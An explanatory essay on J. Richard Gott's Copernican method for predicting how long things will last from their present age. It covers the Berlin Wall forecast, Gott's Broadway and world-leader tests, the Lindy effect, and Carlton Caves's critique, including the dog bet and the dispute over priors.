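# William Poundstone on J. Richard Gott's Copernican Method of Prediction

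## The Berlin Wall and the rule Gott drew from it

Gott's rule, also called the "delta-t argument" or "Copernican method", is a formula for predicting how much longer something will last when the forecaster knows only its present age. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, in a paper called "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects". He and others have since applied it to Broadway shows, governments, marriages and the human species. Critics have objected from the start that age alone is not enough information for a prediction.

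The journalist William Poundstone describes the rule, related ideas and the dispute over them in *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019; published in Britain as *How to Predict Everything*). He says in a Q&A about the book that he likes to find subjects on which many smart people disagree. The book is about the doomsday argument, which uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how long humanity will survive. Poundstone at first thought it "completely nuts", but he came to believe that Gott's version contains no error and that, given its modest assumptions, its predictions are valid statements of probability. According to Leon (2020), who reviewed the book for the bookseller NHBS, Poundstone explains in the first half why he thinks twelve common refutations of the doomsday argument fail. *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* (2019), a review in RealClearBooks, describes him as persuasive first for one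 point of view and then for its opposite.

The Copernican principle in the title of Gott's paper is an old working assumption of astronomy that an observer's location is unlikely to be special. Astronomers generalised it from Copernicus's model, which moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe. In *A grim reckoning*, a popular article for *New Scientist*, Gott (1997) gives the example of Edwin Hubble, who saw about equal numbers of galaxies receding in every direction. Astronomers concluded that the universe must look that way from every galaxy, rather than that ours was at the centre of a great explosion. Gott argues that because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, a given observer is probably in an ordinary one. Poundstone, quoted in BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct*, says "we're smack in the middle of Randomville." Gott extended the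 principle from places to moments. His rule depends on this temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that you are not observing a thing at a special moment in its lifetime.

### The visit of 1969

Gott had just graduated from Harvard and was spending the summer in Europe before starting graduate work at Princeton. He went to see the Berlin Wall, which East Germany had put up eight years earlier, in 1961. People at the time wondered whether it was a temporary aberration or a permanent feature of the continent. Gott had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. He was doing Europe "on five dollars a day", as he later told the science writer Timothy Ferris in an interview quoted at length in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). He was looking at the Wall because it happened to be there,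 not to see it go up or come down.

So he divided the Wall's whole history, past and future, into four equal quarters. If his visit fell at a random point in that history, there was a 50% chance that it fell in one of the two middle quarters. He then looked at the two ends of that middle stretch:

- At the earliest point of the middle half, one quarter of the Wall's life has passed and three quarters remain. The future is three times as long as the past.
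- At the latest point, three quarters have passed and one quarter remains. The future is one third as long as the past.

The Wall therefore had a 50% chance of lasting another one third of eight years to three times eight years. Gott told a friend that it would stand for at least 2⅔ more years but no more than 24, which put its end between 1972 and 1993.

East Germany opened the Wall in November 1989, twenty years after the visit. Poundstone (2019) tells the same story in *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for Vox. Retellings of that essay, including BroBible's, give the interval as 21 years because they count to June 1990, when demolition officially began. Both dates fall inside Gott's range.

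### From the middle half to a general formula

The argument also works with figures other than 50%. For the *Nature* paper Gott switched to 95%, the usual standard for a scientific prediction, and considered the middle 95% of a lifetime. That leaves 2.5%, or 1/40, at each end. At the early edge of this middle range, 1/40 of the lifetime has passed and 39/40 remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late edge, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So, with 95% confidence, a thing observed at an ordinary moment has a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

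Both results are cases of one formula, and Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives the shortest route to it. Carlton Caves is a physicist and the rule's most persistent critic. Call the present age *t* and the total lifetime *T*. If the observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, the chance that *t* is no more than some fraction *X* of *T* is simply *X*: there is a 10% chance of being in the first tenth, a 25% chance of being in the first quarter, and so on. But to be within the first fraction *X* of the lifetime is the same thing as having at least (1/*X* − 1) times *t* still to come. Write *Y* for 1/*X* − 1, which makes *X* equal to 1/(1+*Y*), and the result is Gott's rule:

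**P(future duration ≥ *Y* × *t*) = 1/(1 + *Y*)**

A thing has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far (*Y* = 1), a 1/4 chance of lasting at least three times as long again (*Y* = 3), and a 3/4 chance of lasting at least a third as long again (*Y* = 1/3). Subtracting 1/4 from 3/4 gives the 50% forecast for the Wall. The Wall stood for twenty more years, two and a half times its age in 1969. By the formula, its chance of surviving at least that long was 1/3.5, or about 29%.

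Gott's rule can be paraphrased as "expect a thing to last about as long as it already has" if that refers to the median future duration, with even odds of a longer or shorter one. The paraphrase is wrong for the average, which is infinite under the rule because the chance of a very long future shrinks so slowly as *Y* grows.

In the *Nature* paper, Gott also derived the formula from exponential decay, the pattern of a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying at any instant however old it is. When someone comes upon such a thing at a random moment, its past and future durations are independent and follow the same distribution. The chance that its future is at least *Y* times as long as its past is then 1/(1+*Y*), whatever the rate of decay. Caves reads this as an illustration of the method, since Gott clearly does not mean to limit the rule to things that decay this way. Caves's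 main objection is that the rule holds for an observer who does not yet know a thing's age, but Gott knew the age of the Wall.

### What confidence costs

Gott's method can also give predictions at confidence levels other than 50%. Poundstone points this out in reply to an imagined reader who finds a 50% forecast "too wishy-washy" and suspects that Gott just got lucky. For any confidence level *f*, the predicted future duration lies between (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*) and (1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) times the present age. The forecasts for the eight-year-old Wall are as follows.

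| Confidence | Multiple of present age | Further years for the Wall | Forecast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2.67 to 24 | 1972 to 1993 |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 0.89 to 72 | 1970 to 2041 |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 0.21 to 312 | 1969 to 2281 |
| 99% | 1/199 to 199 | 0.04 to 1,592 | 1969 to 3561 |

According to the programmer's notes in RetroForth's *Gott*, Poundstone works the 95% case in the book. The programmer calls the range "between 1969 and 2281" "reasonable but uninteresting", which seems fair. Moving from 50% to 95% makes the range nearly fifteen times as wide, and the result would have been of no use to anyone in Berlin, since the Wall might fall in eleven weeks or outlast the next ten generations. Another of Poundstone's examples gives a similarly wide range. In September 1934 the Nazi state was twenty months old, and the rule at 95% would have given it between two more weeks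 and 65 more years; it lasted eleven more years.

The predicted range is wide because the rule uses so little information, and Gott accepts this. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he compares the rule to a telescope that can place an X-ray source only within a large box on the sky. If a better instrument later finds the source in a smaller box inside the first, the first answer was still correct. On this view, forecasters who have more data should use it, and the rule is for cases where nobody does.

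### Weddings, marriages and other conditions

Gott's favourite example of the temporal Copernican principle failing is a wedding. A guest who applies the rule during the reception, when the marriage is a few hours old, will forecast with 95% confidence that it will end within days or weeks. The forecast is unsound because guests are there to see the marriage begin, so they are not observing it at a random point. Gott rules out forecasting the age of the universe on related grounds: intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and can witness only part of its history. For a person's lifespan, he recommends using statistics on people who have already died. But he invited readers of *New Scientist* to use the arrival of the magazine to forecast their current relationship, their employer or their country, because the day an issue arrives has no special connection with the history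 of any of these.

The same logic applies to a marriage already under way. On the day *Nature* published the paper, Prince Charles and Princess Diana had been married for 11.8 years. The 95% range for the marriage's remaining length ran from about three and a half months to 460 years, and the couple divorced 3.26 years later. Gott notes that the marriage's future was 1/3.6 as long as its past, well within a factor of 39.

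Poundstone opens the book with this couple, and his version shows how easy it is to reverse the rule's odds when putting them into words. He uses a confidence of 90% and writes that Gott's formula predicted a 90% chance that the marriage "would end in as little as 1.3 more years". RetroForth rightly calls the sentence misleading. One ninth of 11.8 years is 1.3 years, and 1/(1 + 1/9) is 90%, so the rule gave the marriage a 90% chance of lasting *at least* another 1.3 years and a 10% chance of ending sooner.

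The royal marriage raises a harder question than the wedding does, which is whether a forecaster should ignore other relevant information. Charles and Diana had been married for 11.8 years when Gott's paper came out, but they had publicly separated five months earlier, in December 1992. The publication date was random with respect to their marriage, as the rule requires, yet anyone who read a newspaper knew much more about the marriage than its age. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, complains that Gott says too little about when the method applies in practice, although Gott's examples suggest that he would use it very widely. Bostrom describes a case in which it plainly should not apply. If you belong to a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, and the explosives are already in the truck, the monument's age is a poor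 guide to how much longer it will stand, even if you are observing it at an ordinary moment in its history.

Bostrom also points out that Gott could have visited Berlin when there was no Wall, before it went up or after it came down. A traveller who arrives at an arbitrary date is more likely to find a long-lived wall standing than a short-lived one, so finding it there is some evidence that it will last. Gott's argument omits this evidence. Bostrom argues that the argument is safe to use only when there is a reason to think that the observation had to fall within the thing's lifetime, however long or short that lifetime was going to be, and a summer holiday provides no such reason.

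### How much the Wall proves

The story of the Wall is very weak evidence for Gott's rule, though it is the rule's best publicity. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists it first in "a track record of successful predictions".

Gott gave his Berlin Wall forecast even odds. If his rule is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its forecasts that come true, half of all such forecasts should fail. A single result, whether a success or a failure, is therefore weak evidence about the rule. One hit favours Gott by a factor of 2.5 over a worse forecaster whose "50%" ranges contain the true value only one time in five, but luck could easily produce that hit. Restating the forecast at 95% does not help, because a range running to 2281 was very likely to include the Wall's fall.

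The forecast also succeeded fairly narrowly. Gott saw the Wall about 28% of the way through its life, and the middle half begins at 25%. The forecast would have failed if the Wall had stood until the autumn of 1993. The definition of the Wall's end also leaves some room for interpretation. In the *Nature* paper, Gott defines it as the point when the Wall is destroyed or when no visitors are left to observe it, whichever comes first. Tourists still visit stretches of the Wall in Berlin. Nobody would seriously say that it has survived, since everyone in 1969 meant a closed border, but Gott and his readers settled on that meaning after the event.

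A bigger problem is that the public might never have heard of the forecast if it had failed. Gott made it to a friend. After the Wall came down, he was "intrigued that the approach seemed to work", and in time he wrote the paper. According to a summary of the *New Yorker* profile by Ferris (1999), in *How to Predict Everything*, the success spurred him to publish. If the Wall had come down in 1971, or was still standing in 1994, he might not have written the paper, and the forecast would have been forgotten like other tourists' guesses. By Gott's own reckoning, each kind of miss, too early or too late, had a one in four chance. If only a success could have made the forecast famous, its fame is no evidence that the method works.

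Gott's *Nature* paper uses both the Wall and Stonehenge, which he first saw in the same year, as illustrations. Stonehenge was then about 3,868 years old, so the rule gave it a 50 percent chance of lasting between roughly 1,290 and 11,600 more years. Only the Wall was young enough for its forecast to succeed within Gott's career. No one now alive will see the Stonehenge forecast succeed, though it could still fail if the monument were demolished early.

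None of this refutes the rule, because its derivation does not depend on the Berlin Wall. A proper test would need many forecasts, all made on a date that nobody chose to suit them, and a full count of both hits and misses.

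## Broadway shows, world leaders and the Lindy effect

Gott began a test of that kind on 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper came out. He listed all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays and musicals in *The New Yorker*, telephoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and waited for the shows to close. The date had nothing to do with the theatre, and he tracked every show on the list, so any failed forecasts would be counted.

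Thirty-six of the shows had closed by 1997, when Gott described the test in *New Scientist*. Two years later he told Ferris that he was "batting a thousand". In 2007 he said that 40 had closed, all within the limits of his 95% forecasts. He gave the dates of five shows in days, from which their forecasts can be calculated.

| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 | 95% forecast of further run | Actual further run | Further run ÷ age |
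|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 days | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days | 1.4 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days | 32 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 6 days to 24 years | 234 days | 1.0 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 days | 20 days to 83 years | 2,803 days | 3.6 |
| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days | 0.7 |

*Marisol* had been open for a week. Dividing and multiplying that week by 39 gave a predicted future run of between about four hours and 39 weeks, and the show closed ten days later, well within that range. *Cats* had been running for more than ten years under the slogan "Now and Forever". Gott explains that he knew the slogan was false because, if *Cats* ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live in the distant future, when the show was almost as old as the universe, and the audiences of 1993 would be implausibly early.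 *Cats* closed in September 2000.

Of the five, only *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came near a limit, and it would have fallen outside the range if it had run six months longer. The 50% range that Gott used for the Berlin Wall, from a third of the present age to three times the present age, is a harder test. *Marisol*, *Oleanna* and *Cats* fell within that range, and the other two did not. Three out of five is close to the expected 50%, although five shows is a small sample and Gott picked them as notable examples.

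The ranges are wide enough that mistakes in the dates need not change the result. *Oleanna* opened on 25 October 1992 according to Playbill's *Today in Theatre History*, which makes it 214 days old on the day of the test, not 226. The theatre may have counted previews, but the result is the same with either figure.

Gott did not name the four shows still open in 2007. One was almost certainly *The Phantom of the Opera*, which opened on Broadway in January 1988 and closed in April 2023, having run for a further 5.6 times its age on the test date. All four had already outlasted their lower limits, so Gott's predictions for them could fail only if they ran too long. *The Lindy Effect*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2023), reports that 42 of the 44 shows had closed by 2016, again all within the limits. *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a thread on the forum MetaFilter,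 quotes Gott's remark that he "could even be wrong about those two" and still be at least 95% right.

A perfect score is slightly better than expected, since forecasts at 95% confidence should fail one time in twenty, or about twice in 44 shows. If the shows were independent, the chance of no failures in the first 42 would be about 12%, so Gott was a little lucky, but not suspiciously so.

### The world leaders

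Gott ran a larger test on the 313 heads of state and government who held power in independent countries on the same day in 1993. By July 2003 the formula's predictions had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. The success rate among the 312 decided cases was 94.55%, and the 17 failures were very close to the 15 or 16 expected under the rule. Ord gives Gott's later figure as 94% of all 313. The undecided case had probably become a failure by then, since 295 out of 313 is 94.2%, while 296 would round to 95%.

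The count assumes that no leader stays in office past the age of 100. Gott needed an assumption like this because the upper limits are so remote. Elizabeth II had reigned for 15,086 days in May 1993, so her forecast ran from 386 more days to about 1,600 more years. The assumption let him record a success while she was still on the throne. John Major had been the British prime minister for 938 days, so his forecast ran from 24 more days to another century. He left office 1,435 days later.

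In his 2007 New York Times column *A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization*, John Tierney wrote that Gott's "prophetic credentials have strengthened" since 1993, and cited Gott's predictions about Broadway plays and political leaders among the successes.

### Why the scores come out near 95%

The scores would have been much the same however long plays and governments usually last. If every show in a city ran for exactly 100 days and a new one opened every day, the shows running on any given date would be spread evenly over all ages from 0 to 100 days. Gott's 95% forecast would be right for every show between 2.5 and 97.5 days old, which is 95% of them. Yet his rule would give a 90-day-old show an even chance of running at least another 90 days, even though people in the city would know it had only ten left.

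Ord proves the general point for the simplest forecast, that a thing's remaining lifetime will equal its current age. He draws each lifetime as a horizontal bar and makes this forecast at every moment along it. The forecast is too low in the first half of each bar and too high in the second, so half of all the forecasts err in each direction, whatever the lengths of the bars. The same reasoning applies to the middle 95% of each bar.

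Gott's method even works for human lifespans, though nobody would predict them this way. Gott calculated from world actuarial tables that his 95% range would be right for 96% of the people alive on the day his paper appeared. Yet the method gives a five-year-old an even chance of dying before the age of ten and an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. The first forecast is far too pessimistic and the second far too optimistic, but these errors balance across the population. Ord points out that an actuary's estimates of median remaining life are just as well balanced and have much smaller errors.

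So the rule is calibrated across the whole list, but that calibration does not carry over to a single show once the forecaster knows its age. Caves's proof about known ages relies on this difference. Gott himself says that his success rate for people is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and the very old.

The two tests could have disproved the assumption that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day. If most of the world's governments had fallen the week before, the list would have been full of new leaders, many of whom would have outlasted their predicted upper limits. Broadway has a milder problem of this sort, because many shows open in the spring. The results suggest that neither theatre nor politics was far enough from a steady state to spoil the predictions.

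### Too wide to fail

Caves complains that Gott's ranges are so wide that he can hardly help being right. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott gave it between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves writes that anyone could have put down a similar range without any analysis. Others had the same reaction. Farnam Street's blog post *Copernican Principle* calls the theatre predictions "well, broad". In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, the science journalist James Glanz (2000) recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott was 95% sure that they would not win in the next two years but would do so before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005.

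Gott's reply is his comparison with a coarse X-ray telescope, which he illustrates with three 95% forecasts for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days:

- From the age of the presidency alone, Clinton would stay for another 3 to 4,953 days.
- From the time that earlier presidents had spent in office, he would stay for another 72 to 4,295 days.
- From the constitutional limit of two terms, together with the past rates of re-election, death and resignation, he would stay for another 226 to 2,796 days.

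Clinton served both terms and left after 2,795 days. Each forecast was right, and each was narrower than the one before. Gott told Glanz that his own formula is "maybe the best estimate you have in cases where your prior information is weak".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a wide range is a wrong one. But Caves's stronger point is about the odds the rule assigns within the range. By 30 November 1999 *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and under the rule it had one chance in five of running for at least another 68.6 years and one in twenty of running for at least another 326. It closed 285 days later. That was within the 95% range, which started at 161 days, but the rule implied only about a 4% chance of the show closing so soon. When Elizabeth II was 67, in May 1993, the rule implied an even chance that she would still be queen at 108, but she died in 2022, aged 96.

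The telescope comparison fails here because an astronomer with a blurred image can't tell on which side of the centre the source lies, while someone who knows roughly how long queens live, or how long musicals run, can see which way Gott's forecast is likely to err. For theatre, Caves lists several time scales, known durations that make some lifetimes likelier than others: the wait for the first reviews, the time a producer will go on paying for a losing show, the yearly cycle of openings and closings, and the time it takes a star to get bored. A show that survives all of these still has to survive changes in audience taste, which happen over ten to thirty years. Caves thinks Gott gets away with his forecasts for plays partly because nobody has developed good statistical models of how long plays last.

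### From Lindy's delicatessen to a power law

The idea that age is a good sign has a separate history in show business. In 1964 Albert Goldman published an article called "Lindy's Law" in *The New Republic*, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss whose careers were rising and whose were falling. They believed that past exposure was bad for a career because a comedian has a fixed stock of material. Someone who took on a weekly television show would soon use it up, while someone who stuck to guest appearances could last into old age.

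In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot kept the name but almost reversed its meaning. He wrote in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* that however long a person's collected works already are, they will on average continue for an equal additional amount. Nassim Taleb extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) from careers to anything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan, such as a book or a technology. In his example, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty, and if it survives ten more years it can expect another fifty. Taleb also writes that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but in his example each year adds only one year.

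The Lindy effect now usually means this pattern, in which a thing's expected future grows with its age. People often associate Gott with the effect, but Ord notes that Gott never mentions it explicitly. In *The Lindy Effect*, the mathematician John Cook (2012) contrasts three kinds of survival. A person's risk of dying rises with age, so the old have less time left. An atom's risk of decaying is constant, so its age is irrelevant. A technology's risk of disappearing falls as it ages, so an old technology will probably outlast a new one.

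The exact version of the effect is a power law. Suppose that the chance of surviving past age *t* falls in proportion to *t*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is some positive number. To find the chance that a thing of age *t* will last at least *Y* times *t* longer, divide the chance of reaching age (1 + *Y*)*t* by the chance of reaching age *t*. The *t* cancels, leaving:

**P(future duration ≥ *Y* × *t*) = (1 + *Y*)⁻ᵃ**

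When *a* = 1 this is Gott's rule. Other values give different forecasts.

| Value of *a* | Median future | Average future | Chance of lasting at least three times its age longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 × age | infinite | 1/2 |
| 1 (Gott's rule) | 1 × age | infinite | 1/4 |
| 2 (Mandelbrot, Taleb's example) | 0.41 × age | 1 × age | 1/16 |

"It will last as long again" can therefore mean two incompatible things. Gott means that a forty-year-old book has an even chance of staying in print for at least another forty years. Mandelbrot means that such books last another forty years on average. A few very durable books raise that average, so any one book has an even chance of lasting only about seventeen more years.

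Taleb takes the effect as a sign of robustness, but Ord shows that it can appear even when nothing gets more robust. Suppose that half of all new shows are flops with a 50% chance of closing each month, and half are hits with a 5% chance. In the first month, about 27% of the shows will close. Six months later, nearly all the flops have gone and the monthly closing rate among the survivors is about 6%, though no individual show has become safer. Ord also finds that if the risks are constant but spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the survivors come to follow a power law with *a* = 1, as in Gott's rule.

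The Lindy effect lasts only if the risks within the group range down to zero. If everything in the group faces some minimum risk, the effect fades over time. Changing taste probably sets such a minimum on Broadway. If so, the rule should do worst with the longest-running shows, as it did with *Cats* in 1999.

### Evidence for the effect

Gott's two tests cannot settle whether plays or leaders follow the Lindy effect, because his rule would be right 95% of the time even in the city where every show runs for 100 days. Comparing the prospects of old and young things gives better evidence. Gott cites a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power predicted future time in power with more confidence than any other variable they examined. This suggests that a government's age helps predict how long it will last, but it does not show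 that the future grows in exact proportion to the past.

Caves offers a formula for cases between Gott's rule and a constant risk. He lets the yearly risk of ending fall with age, but more slowly than in Gott's rule, and keeps a time scale in the calculation. For the journal *Nature* he tries a scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. Gott's rule gives the journal a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years from 1993. A constant risk of one in 60 per year gives it 13%, and Caves's intermediate version gives it about 30%. For another 492 years the three figures are 20%, 0.03% and 3%. Caves does not insist on any of these numbers, but they show how much a long forecast depends on the choice of model, even when each model uses the same age for the journal.

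His formula belongs to the Weibull family, a standard set of lifetime models in which a "shape" of 1 means a constant risk and a lower shape means a risk that falls with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fits such models to six kinds of Wikipedia content and finds shapes between 0.17 and 0.35, so the longer a passage has survived, the safer it is. The effect is strongest for the most volatile content. The suggested explanation is selection, since editors have repeatedly checked the facts that survive many edits. These results support the Lindy effect in the broad sense, but a Weibull distribution is not Gott's power law, and its forecasts still depend on a time scale.

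### Poundstone on stocks

The introduction to Science Focus' podcast interview *William Poundstone* lists uses of the formula in Poundstone's book, including Broadway runs, stock market investments and the number of Harry Potter books that go missing from libraries. Poundstone argues that a "Copernican outlook" casts doubt on the old rule that shares do better than bonds in the long run.

Poundstone relies on Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, who examined every stock on the three main American exchanges from 1926 to 2015. The median stock lasted barely seven years. Most did worse than US Treasury bills, even with dividends reinvested, and the most common return was close to a total loss. A tiny minority of companies produced most of the market's gains. Poundstone says people find this hard to believe because they think of indexes such as the S&P 500, which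 contain companies that have already succeeded and quickly drop those that stop succeeding. Judging stocks by an index is like judging marriages at a wedding, because neither sample is typical.

The seven-year figure is a reason not to assume that a newly listed company will be one of the winners. It is less useful for a stock picked from today's listings, because long-lived stocks stay listed for longer and so make up a larger share of any day's listings than of all stocks ever issued. The figure also does not test Gott's rule, which gives a stock that has traded for thirty years an even chance of trading for thirty more. Testing the rule would require counting how many of the stocks that reached thirty years went on to reach sixty. Records go back to 1926, so an investor could do this, and by Gott's own advice should then use the count instead of his formula.

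## The bet on old dogs and Laplace's sunrise problem

Dogs are a harder test of Gott's forecasts than plays or governments, because most people know roughly how long a dog lives. In late 1999 Carlton Caves e-mailed the staff and students of his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about their pets. He drew up a notarised list of 24 dogs, with each dog's name, breed and date of birth. Six were more than ten years old, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age as of 3 December 1999.

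Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered odds of 2:1, so Gott would win $2,000 for every dog that did and lose $1,000 for every dog that did not. If he trusted his rule, he could expect to gain $500 a bet, or $3,000 in all. (Caves put the total at $6,000 when he proposed the bet, but his 2008 figure of $3,000 is correct.) Gott would lose money overall only if fewer than two of the six dogs succeeded, which had a 7/64 chance, or 11%, under his rule.

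Gott turned the offer down. "I don't do bets," he says in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). When Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008, all six dogs had died. None could have reached twice its age at the time of the offer before December 2009, so Gott would have lost all six bets, a total of $6,000. Under the rule, each dog had at most a 46% chance of dying in the eight and a half years before Caves checked, so the chance of all six dying was less than 1%.

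Caves took the refusal as proof that Gott did not believe his own predictions. But many people never bet on anything, whatever they believe. Gott also had another, more important reason for declining.

### A random dog

Gott objected that Caves had chosen the sample unfairly. He argued that his rule applies to a random dog, or equivalently to all 24, and that the oldest and youngest dogs on a list are "special by definition". He proposed scoring his 95% forecast on the whole list instead. In April 2000 all 24 dogs were still alive, so every one had passed its lower limit of 1/39 of its age. The longest-lived dog on record had lived 29.4 years, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough to outlive their upper limits without breaking that record. Gott therefore expected a success rate of 92%, 96% or 100%, depending on how many of the two did so. He added that the rule should also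 work for a reader's own dog, because that dog is unlikely to be special.

Gott has a point about the sample. Caves picked the oldest dogs because he knew roughly how long dogs live, and even someone who did not know could have guessed from the 24 ages that these six were near the end of their lives. The temporal Copernican principle also implies only that the predictions will score well across the whole list.

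But Gott's forecasts are usually for single things whose age he knows. The owner of a twelve-year-old dog has not picked it from a list, and Gott's advice about "your dog" gives it an even chance of reaching 24. He also doesn't avoid unusually old things. On 20 October 1999, the day before Caves sent his first e-mail, *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed Gott for an article that applied the rule to 14 famous things, including Stonehenge, the Pantheon and the Great Wall of China. Some of these are among the oldest buildings in the world, and they seem to be as special as the oldest dogs in a physics department.

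### What the age changes

Caves's argument explains how the rule can do well on the 24 dogs and badly on the six. It has four steps:

1. Start with a prior, the probabilities that you give to the possible total lifetimes before you know the thing's age.
2. Assume that the thing was equally likely to begin at any date. This is Caves's version of the temporal Copernican principle.
3. Now learn that the thing is in progress, but not when it began. Long lifetimes become more probable than they were in the prior, because a thing that lasts four times as long is four times as likely to be in progress on a given date. Whatever the lifetime is, you are equally likely to be at any point in it. Gott's rule follows, and the prior makes no difference.
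4. Finally, learn the age. You can now strike out every lifetime shorter than that, and the remaining lifetimes go back to the relative probabilities they had in the prior.

The fourth step works because two effects cancel. A lifetime four times as long is four times as likely to be in progress today, but only a quarter as likely to be in any particular year of its span.

Suppose a country builds two walls every year, one that will stand for ten years and one for forty. At any time 50 walls are standing, ten short-lived and 40 long-lived, and half of the 50 are in the first half of their lives, as Gott's rule requires. A traveller learns that the wall he is looking at is two years old. Only two walls are that age, one of each kind, so his is equally likely to be either, as it was on the day it was built. Either kind will stand for at least another eight years, yet the rule gives only a 20%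 chance of that. If the wall is 30 years old, it will be gone within ten years, but the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 30.

So once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on the prior. Write *S*(*x*) for the prior probability that a thing lasts at least as long as *x*. Then, for a thing of age *t*:

**P(future duration ≥ *Y* × *t*) = *S*((1 + *Y*)*t*) / *S*(*t*)**

This agrees with Gott's rule at every age only if *S*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*, which is the Lindy power law with *a* = 1. Equivalently, the prior density, which gives the relative probability of each exact lifetime *T*, must be proportional to 1/*T*². Such a prior is scale-free, meaning it has the same form in minutes as in centuries and implies no typical duration. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best available forecast for someone who cannot identify any time scale.

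Human lifespans have an obvious time scale. Caves imagines knocking at the wrong door and finding a party for a woman's 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 1/2 chance of living past 100 and a 1/3 chance of living past 150. A sensible forecast would be based on the known distribution of lifespans among people who reached 50.

In another of Caves's examples, terrorists lock you in a room with a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes. They drug you, and when you wake, the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed. Under the rule, you have an even chance of at least another 20 minutes, but only ten remain. If you could only hear the timer, you would be right to think you were equally likely to be at any point in the half hour, but that no longer holds once you read the time.

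A time scale can come from something other than a natural lifespan. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series since 1908, and Gott's rule gave even odds that they would go another 99 years without winning. Caves pointed out that players and owners change much faster than that. If each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of another 99 years without a win would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's rule had given them about an 8% chance of winning by then, while the assumption of equal chances had given them 26%. This single result is slight evidence for Caves.

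### Buch, Jeffreys and the geysers

Gott did not discuss priors in his 1993 paper. P. Buch raised the subject in a letter to *Nature* the following year. Buch took a prior for the total lifetime *T* and multiplied it by 1/*T*, the probability density of observing the thing at its actual age if every moment of its life is equally likely. This gives Gott's rule if the prior density is proportional to 1/*T*. But the probabilities in such a prior add up to infinity, not one, and Buch concluded that the rule was unreasonable. He also objected that it contradicts the exponential decay of atoms.

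In his published reply, Gott adopted Buch's calculation and defended the prior, known as the Jeffreys prior after Harold Jeffreys, who recommended it in 1939 for a positive quantity with no known upper limit. Gott argued that the infinite total is not a problem because the probabilities add up to one once the age is known, and Caves agrees. Gott conceded that his method does not apply to atoms when the decay rate is known, but maintained that it applies when the rate is unknown.

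Jeffreys illustrated the prior with a traveller who arrives in a strange town, sees a tram numbered 100, and tries to estimate how many trams there are, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. For a town with *n* trams, the prior is proportional to 1/*n*, and the chance of seeing tram 100 is also 1/*n* if *n* is at least 100. Together they give a 50% chance of 200 or more trams and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. Gott gets the same figures from the Copernican principle, because a random passenger has a 50% chance of boarding a tram numbered in the lower half.

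Gott's prior is thus 1/*T* and Caves's is 1/*T*². Caves calls the Buch–Gott calculation "dead wrong" and says it mixes two populations. The factor of 1/*T* for the observation is correct only for things in progress, so the prior must also describe things in progress, among which long-lived things are over-represented. If the lifetimes of all things that ever exist follow 1/*T*², the lifetimes of those in progress today follow 1/*T*.

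The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, reply that nothing in Gott's work requires his prior to cover everything that ever exists. The prior can apply from the outset to things already in progress, and then the calculation is sound. Caves's own equations support this reply, since his 1/*T*² prior turns into the Jeffreys prior at the third step of his argument. The two sides therefore agree on the forecast for someone who knows of no time scale, and disagree here mostly about whether the prior describes everything that ever exists or only things in progress.

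Monton and Kierland also defend the idea that age can be informative. They imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks show that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. They argue that the visitor should expect the second to go on for longer. This is compatible with Caves's formula. Someone who has no idea whether eruptions last for minutes or decades learns from the clock, because ruling out the short lifetimes leaves mostly long ones. Monton and Kierland support the choice of prior with a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the Jeffreys prior is required if forecasts should not depend on the date and should contain the same numbers whether the clock counts minutes or years.

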